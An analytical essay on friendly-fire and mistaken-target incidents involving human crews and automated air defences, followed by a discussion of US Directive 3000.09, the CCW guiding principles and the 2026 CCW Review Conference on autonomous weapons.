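These figures have an advantage over the wartime ones because they include missions that did no harm. But nobody dies at the training center, so soldiers may take less care. Dust can block the lasers, and the resident opposing force is so good that it inflates total losses, which makes the share caused by friendly fire look small. The mistakes also differed in kind from those in the Patriot incidents. In half of the 18 cases RAND examined, the crew would have held fire if it had known where a neighbouring unit was. Only about a sixth would have required an IFF device to prevent them.

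### Mistaken attacks by people

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. They had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The pilots had looked at their targets before firing. *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, an encyclopedia article, states that they reported visually identifying two Hinds, a Soviet-designed type. An American radar aircraft was supposed to identify unknown aircraft in the area, but one of its officers told investigators that no one was responsible for tracking the Black Hawks.

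This is good evidence that pilots can misidentify aircraft they see with their own eyes, but it does not show that pilots are worse than Patriot. The method that gives Patriot a fratricide rate of 18 per cent would give the two pilots a rate of 100 per cent for that day, which does not measure how well pilots recognise helicopters in general.

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, including 14 of the charity's staff. The crew thought they were firing at a different building several hundred metres away. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the hospital was on the military's "no strike" list, but that the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without adequate preparation. One of its main communications systems failed on the way, cutting the crew off from several headquarters.

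People chose the target at Kunduz and had time to study it, so the case shows that human judgment can fail badly even when no computer classifies the targets. But equipment problems also contributed, and calculating an error rate would require knowing how many similar strikes hit the right building.

Crews using less automated air defences than Aegis or Patriot have also destroyed airliners. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. On 8 January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor battery fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), which had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. By Iran's account, the Tor crew had moved their launcher without realigning it properly. The resulting error of more than 100 degrees misled them about the airliner's direction, and they fired without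 permission after failing to reach their commanders. Like the IFF indicator on the Vincennes, the Tor gave misleading information because someone had not adjusted it by hand.

These cases show that such mistakes are not limited to highly automated systems, but they do not show that less automation is more dangerous. Both systems used radar and computers, so their crews were not working unaided. The death tolls mostly reflect the size of the aircraft, and the number of airliners that crews correctly left alone is again missing. Dutch investigators counted 160 airline flights over eastern Ukraine on the day of the MH17 shootdown. That day's rate of one loss in 160 flights is not a sensible estimate of how often a Buk crew mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft.

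### Why the records are hard to compare

Governments keep much of the evidence secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. In the Black Hawk case, the Pentagon stopped GAO from interviewing key officials, arguing that congressional interference would compromise the independence of military justice, according to GAO's review, excerpted in U.S. Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq*. Investigators have never publicly identified the Buk crew that shot down MH17, so it is unclear what their display showed. The main account of what went wrong at the Tor battery comes from the government that operated it.

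Armed forces also have reasons to investigate their own mistakes gently. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) found serious flaws in an Army inquiry into a 1991 incident in which American troops killed one of their own soldiers and wounded another. The inquiry cleared the officers of responsibility without trying to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire.

Selective reporting probably hides both human and machine errors, in unknown proportions, so it is hard to tell whether it makes people or machines look better. A soldier killed by his own side's artillery in a jungle could easily be counted as killed by the enemy, while a missile battery's mistake leaves wreckage and sometimes a recording. But a false alarm that a Patriot officer overrules may leave no public trace.

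Definitions differ as well. Gadsden and Outteridge, two British defence analysts, found that British boards of inquiry each chose their own method and had no agreed categories for causes, which made it hard to combine cases or detect trends. They proposed 12 categories and tested them on ten incidents, but they chose those incidents because good records existed. In December 2026 the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", which it defined as attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Neither term covers attacks on civilians, such as the Vincennes and Kunduz attacks.

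Researchers have done little to fill the gaps. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025) calls a preliminary study by Hawkins and Visco the only significant work on friendly-fire casualties since the Second World War. That judgment seems to undervalue the Vietnam surveys, but it gives some idea of how limited the record is.

Even complete records could mislead, because armed forces use automation for different missions. Suppose an army uses automatic mode mainly during heavy attacks, when everyone makes more mistakes. In these invented figures, an error is an attack on a friendly aircraft, and the totals are encounters with friendly aircraft:

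| | Quiet days | Heavy attacks | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew approves each shot | 10 errors in 10,000 (0.1%) | 5 in 100 (5%) | 15 in 10,100 (0.15%) |
| Automatic mode | 1 error in 2,000 (0.05%) | 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) | 26 in 3,000 (0.87%) |

Automatic mode has half the error rate in both conditions, yet its overall error rate is almost six times as high. The overall rate can also make automatic mode look too good. An army that allows it only in empty airspace will have an excellent record, but that record is weak evidence of how reliable the mode is.

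The hardest problem is the lack of a purely human alternative for comparison. Nobody can shoot down a ballistic missile by eye. The F-15 pilots had radar and an IFF interrogator, and the gunship at Kunduz relied on electronic sensors. In practice, the choice is between different ways of dividing the work between people and machines.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use one task, such as protecting an airfield from aircraft and missiles, and give the same series of encounters to crews who choose their own targets, crews who approve a computer's proposals, crews who can only stop the computer, and the computer alone. Each would need the same radar data and time. Otherwise the results might reflect differences in the sensors rather than in who made the decision.

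The test encounters would have to include dull ones, in which the right response is to do nothing, as well as ones with broken transponders, false tracks and enemies trying to deceive the defence. Testers would have to define an error before seeing any results, and they should not tell crews which encounters are difficult. Crews should work long enough to become bored, because an hour of close attention in a simulator is a poor model of a month on duty.

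A fair comparison has to count failures to stop an enemy attack as well as friendly fire, since a battery that never fires kills no friendly forces but protects nobody. The Office of Technology Assessment drew this tradeoff as a curve. As rules against fratricide become stricter, deaths from friendly fire fall, but past a certain point deaths from enemy fire rise faster. The Office cites an allegation from 1991 that strict identification rules let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Pentagon thought a ground-based missile was more likely to have shot down the jet.

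Such a test must be large when errors are rare. By the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive), testers would need about 47,000 encounters with crews and another 47,000 with the machine to show that the machine had halved an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If they used only difficult encounters, in which crews attacked a friendly aircraft one time in 20, about 900 for each would be enough. They would then have to estimate how often such encounters occur in war. Armed forces could help by recording every encounter, including near misses and times when a crew rightly did nothing.

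Finally, the testers should report the number of people killed in each error and how many errors occurred together, as well as the average.

### Would equal error rates settle the matter?

Even if such a test found that a crew and an autonomous system made mistakes equally often, someone could still prefer the crew because the system's mistakes could do more harm. Scharre defines risk as both the probability and the consequences of a failure, and an error rate measures only the probability.

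Two air defence systems could each destroy an average of one friendly aircraft a year over 20 years. One might destroy about one each year. The other might make no mistakes for 19 years, then destroy 20 in an afternoon after a software update makes every battery fire on friendly aircraft. Losing 20 aircraft at once could lead to defeat in a battle or break up an alliance, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from smaller mistakes first.

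Accountability may also differ between human and machine errors. After MH17, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in absentia. Nobody had publicly identified the crew, but the convictions were possible because prosecutors could trace who had arranged for the launcher. After Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. These results are imperfect, but in both cases investigators could examine the decisions people had made.

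Another objection is moral. Many people would judge a frightened soldier's mistake differently from a machine's, even if both were equally deadly. Soldiers already treat some deaths differently from others. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a death from friendly fire damages morale and cohesion far more than a similar loss inflicted by the enemy.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that the comparison can account for most of these differences. Testers can give more weight to large failures, and armies can limit how many weapons run the same software or receive an update on the same day. A law can make a named commander or certifier responsible before anyone uses the weapon. Human errors can also cluster. Reports in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* suggest that a single Kuwaiti fighter destroyed all three American jets lost over Kuwait in March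 2026. If so, one pilot repeated the same mistake before anyone stopped him.

The reply does not address the objection that no machine should make the decision. Against other objections, it gets stronger as the gap between the error rates widens. If the autonomous system killed half as many people by mistake as the crew, keeping the crew in charge would mean accepting extra deaths so that a person makes the decision. If the rates were equal, keeping the crew would not mean extra deaths, and the risk of a large simultaneous failure would be a good reason to do so.

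## How the lessons entered US policy and international principles

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The central standard in both versions is that a weapon's design must let the people using it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and because it is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

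It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the directive again since 2023. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the department's definitions, which suggests that they were still in force. The directive may soon apply to more weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for settling the plan's details, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

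### What the directive requires

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explained the 2012 version of the directive to the CCW's expert group. One purpose of the directive is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The paper counts accidental attacks on civilians and friendly forces as unintended, so the term covers the Vincennes and both Patriot shootdowns. It would not cover the strongest version of the Libyan story, because a commander who sends a drone to destroy retreating trucks intends the attack.

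An attack on an authorised target can still be unintended if the situation has changed since launch, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. A weapon therefore has to finish its attacks within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

Other rules cover the whole life of a weapon. Before the Pentagon fields a system that uses autonomy in a new way, testers must assess it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and look for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings. Designers must protect it against tampering. Officials must certify that operators are suitably trained, and commanders may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and training. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures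 for switching functions on and off.

Senior officials review weapons that use autonomy in new ways before formal development and again before fielding. These reviews are the directive's strongest safeguard because they let someone outside the development programme reject a weapon. But they don't apply to every autonomous weapon. The 2012 directive had lighter rules for supervised defensive systems, such as Patriot when it engages missiles in automatic mode.

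### Why "judgment" and not "control"

Many states want a rule about human control. The United States objected that the term "human control" could obscure the real difficulties. It argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike can control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment. This argument resembles Hawley's criticism of poorly trained Patriot crews, and it shows that American officials did not regard a person's approval as enough.

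The officials also argued that taking control away from people can sometimes serve their intentions better. They cited an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The example is convincing for flying but less useful for weapons, because a mistaken takeover usually causes an unwanted climb, while a mistaken missile launch may kill someone. It better supports letting a machine block a launch than letting it start one.

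The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The American paper gives Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx gun as cases in which less human involvement may be more appropriate, because they can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. This is a good argument when the target is a missile, but Patriot's software classified the Tornado, an aircraft, as one. An official deciding how much human judgment is appropriate therefore needs to know both how well the system hits missiles and how often it mistakes other things for them.

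### Which rules came from which accidents

According to the United States, a working group considered the Pentagon's past use of autonomy, "including lessons learned", before the directive was issued. This confirms that experience influenced the policy, but the officials named only one set of accidents when explaining particular rules.

| Rule | Accident it fits | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
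| Train operators in what the system can and cannot do | The Tornado | Officials cited studies of the Patriot shootdowns in 2018 |
| Make the interface readily understandable | The Vincennes | Inferred |
| Show the system's status, with clear steps to activate and deactivate functions | The F-18 | Inferred |
| Test under realistic conditions | The Vincennes and both Patriot cases | Inferred |
| Finish attacks in the intended time, or stop | None of the four incidents | None |

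Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, and his later writing makes the inferences more plausible. His 2016 paper discusses the Patriot fratricides at length to explain how autonomous weapons fail, and separates the probability of a failure from its consequences, as the directive does. But he wrote it four years after the directive, so it cannot show which accidents the group discussed or which rules those accidents prompted.

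Even the evidence on training is limited, because the American paper was written for diplomats six years after the directive and is an official explanation rather than a record of the drafting. Its account of the fratricides is also rather convenient. In its reading of the Patriot studies, operators' mistakes often cause such failures, and crews could avoid them through better training and by following established procedures.

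The point about training is well supported, but the one about procedures does not fit the Tornado shootdown well, because the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement and the procedures themselves were part of the problem.

The link between the interface rule and the Vincennes is a reasonable guess, since Admiral Crowe recommended better displays after that shootdown and anyone reviewing past accidents in 2012 would probably have known about it. It is less certain that the rule would have changed the outcome. Trained sailors could read the altitude on their consoles, and some of them read it correctly into the radio warnings, so Aegis might have qualified as "readily understandable". Crowe's proposal to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending was more specific, and an inspector could have checked it.

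The rule about activation closely fits the F-18 shootdown if Hawley is right that the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready without realising that this would let the computer fire. A display of the current mode, or a procedure that made him state the mode before giving the order, might have stopped him, but neither would have removed the false track.

A rule may not solve the problem it describes. In 2024, twelve years after the Pentagon issued the directive, the sailors on duty aboard the Gettysburg lacked the feedback on system status they needed to know that their ship's IFF had failed.

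The testing rule addresses a weakness that auditors had found in Aegis trials before the Vincennes shootdown, which was that crews could guess where threats would appear. But the Army already had test results showing that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army needed someone with the power to restrict the weapon until engineers corrected the fault. Senior review might do this for a new weapon, but Patriot had been in service for almost two decades by 2003, so a review before fielding would have come far too early to consider the crowded airspace of that year's war.

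### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2019 the CCW's expert group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the convention's members then endorsed. None of them mentions a specific accident, and neither does *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which discusses all eleven. Any influence from the Vincennes or Patriot accidents is therefore a guess. The principles are also broad enough that people who disagree about those accidents can support them.

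#### Human responsibility

Under principle (b), people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The principle covers a weapon's whole life cycle, so after an accident it can be applied to the person who fired, if the operators are blamed, or to the officials who chose the display or the training, if the design is blamed. The United States accepted both applications, writing that designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions under the laws of war.

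But the United States also proposed two limits. One is that investigators must judge a decision by the information available at the time. This does not settle the Vincennes case, because the correct altitude was available on the ship's consoles while Captain Rogers was hearing that the aircraft was descending. His decision is easier to defend if "available" means only what his officers had told him than if it also includes what he could have asked someone to check.

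The other proposed limit is that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the laws of war. This reading is defensible because the law does not demand perfection. It also means a government can affirm human responsibility in principle and still find after an accident that nobody broke the law.

#### Human–machine interaction

According to principle (c), interaction between people and machines should ensure that these weapons are used lawfully. This interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages, and how much is needed depends on the circumstances and on what the weapon can do.

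Bode and Watts could use this principle to argue that an operator must understand the situation at the moment of attack. A defender of Patriot's automatic mode could reply that an officer had exercised control earlier, by switching the mode on. The principle doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so someone who thinks the Vincennes's computer should have had more authority can also accept it.

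The American commentary is more specific about when people may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a lawful target. Whether they may do so depends on how often the machine misidentifies civilian objects as military ones, whether the person weighs its output appropriately against other information, and how urgent the decision is.

It is fair to consider urgency when judging a soldier afterwards, but it is a poor reason for designers to accept a weak check, because people under pressure are least able to catch the machine's mistakes. The crew that fired at the Tornado had one minute to decide and almost no information apart from the machine's, so their approval added little, even though the urgency helps excuse them.

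#### Risk assessment

Principle (g) makes risk assessment and risk reduction part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment, which is hard to oppose. Ding could apply it to the Navy's early decisions about the Aegis display, and Hawley could apply it to the Army's decision to use automatic mode in crowded airspace.

The United States described risk assessment as a way to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and make adjustments. The principle does not set a level of risk at which a government must give up a weapon, which is what ban advocates want. It also doesn't require anyone to delay a weapon when a test finds a fault. An army could assess and record a risk, take the weapon to war anyway, and still claim to have followed the principle.

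In its comments on principle (e), which concerns legal reviews of new weapons, the United States recommended a new review when armed forces plan to use an existing weapon in a significantly different way. This idea is more useful for Patriot, since using a system designed for heavy missile attacks in airspace full of friendly aircraft could count as such a change. But the lawyers would check whether the planned use was lawful, and they might miss a dangerous fault in a lawful weapon.

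#### Using the technology to uphold the law

Under principle (h), governments should consider how these technologies might help them comply with the laws of war. This suits those who think more capable machines could prevent mistakes. The American examples include munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians on the battlefield, automated identification and selection of targets, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. The last fits the Vincennes best because her captain had so little time.

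The United States added that technology could reduce tragedies that happen even when everyone has obeyed the law. This matters for accidental shootdowns because a rule against unlawful attacks may do little to prevent honest mistakes.

The principle only calls for governments to consider the idea. A ban advocate could accept it by supporting software that can warn a crew about a climbing airliner but can't fire weapons. An opponent of a ban could cite it to argue for letting the machine choose the target. Neither the accidents nor the text of the principle settles which of them is right.

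### The 2026 Review Conference

The principles gave diplomats common language but left open whether to write a treaty. In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group finished that work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its report by consensus, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

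Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW. Their proposal did not specify what the protocol should prohibit.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the issue, suggested a slower schedule. His draft gave the group 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 to produce a protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support for some kind of international control looked broad. As evidence, Løvold cited a UN resolution that 163 countries voted for on 29 October.

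The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November, and a clear majority initially backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which favours a treaty, and the account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

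By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets around the operative parts of the proposal to show they had not agreed on them. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the old mandate. In the early hours of Saturday, supporters of a treaty offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

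The resulting mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the legal news service Jurist, governments will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. During the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The seven governments behind the October proposal still wanted a binding protocol.

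Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots complained that the diluted mandate would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

Thöni has a point, because the group's job has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. But the step is small, since the group can still act only by consensus, and Russia or the United States could block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026.

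Neither Løvold's nor Jurist's account of the conference mentions any past accident. A delegate may have cited one in a speech, but the arguments in these accounts were about legal form, procedure and whether existing law is enough. This fits the campaign's wider emphasis on new technology. It also suggests that a more accurate understanding of the Vincennes or Patriot incidents would not have changed the outcome, since Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" did not depend on either.

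The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" could still make accidents harder to prevent. An instrument that only restated existing law would probably do little to stop another Tornado shootdown, particularly if governments accept the American view that an accident is not in itself a violation. Restrictions on how long a weapon operates, how far it can travel or how many missiles it carries would be more useful. The mandate doesn't forbid the expert group from proposing them, though every government would have to agree.

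### What the rules leave undefined

Hawley complained that nobody had clearly defined "positive human control", an older American requirement for air defences. The directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment improves on it in one way, since American officials have explained that pressing a button by reflex involves little judgment. But they have not said how much time, information or understanding would be enough. Two commanders could disagree about whether the same Patriot crew, with one minute to decide and no transponder signal, had used appropriate judgment.

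The training rule has a similar gap. Senior officials must determine that "adequate" training is available before the Pentagon fields a weapon that uses autonomy in a new way. Even Hawley wrote that he no longer knew what adequate training would be. Officials can easily certify that a course exists and that everyone has passed it. They would learn more by inserting false tracks and friendly aircraft with dead transponders into exercises without warning, then recording how often crews refuse to fire. The exercises would also need simulated attacks, so that crews could not pass by always refusing.

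The United States made a serious case for flexible standards, arguing that technology changes so quickly that detailed international standards could become obsolete soon after governments agree on them. A rule such as "every operator must have two minutes" would be useless against a missile that arrives in one. This argument is stronger against fixed numbers than against fixed tests. A government could choose its own displays and training but still have to show, before each deployment, that its crews can recognise the system's known errors.

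The rules also do little about warning signs that appear before anyone dies. The United States recommended procedures for reporting incidents that involve possible violations of the law, to promote accountability. Those procedures would not have covered the false tracks that soldiers saw on Patriot displays in Kuwait in 2003, because a false track does not break the law. Nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines about similar trouble in Jordan. A duty to report false tracks and near misses, and to send the reports to every unit with the same equipment, would have addressed that failure more directly than any of the eleven principles.
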